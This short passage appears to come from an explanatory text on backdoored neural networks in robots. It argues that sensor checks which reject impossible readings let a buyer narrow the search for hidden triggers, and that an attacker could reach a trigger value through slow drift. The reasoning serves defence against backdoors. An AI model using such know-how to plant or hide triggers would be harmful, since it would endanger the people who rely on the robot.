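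If the robot reliably rejects impossible readings, the buyer also doesn't need to search for triggers among them. The hopper's value of 5 for a sine would then be harmless, even if the backdoor stayed in the network. The buyer could focus the search on values that pass the sensor checks, including those an attacker could reach through slow drift. This works only if the robot in use has the same checks and limits that the buyer assumed during the search.
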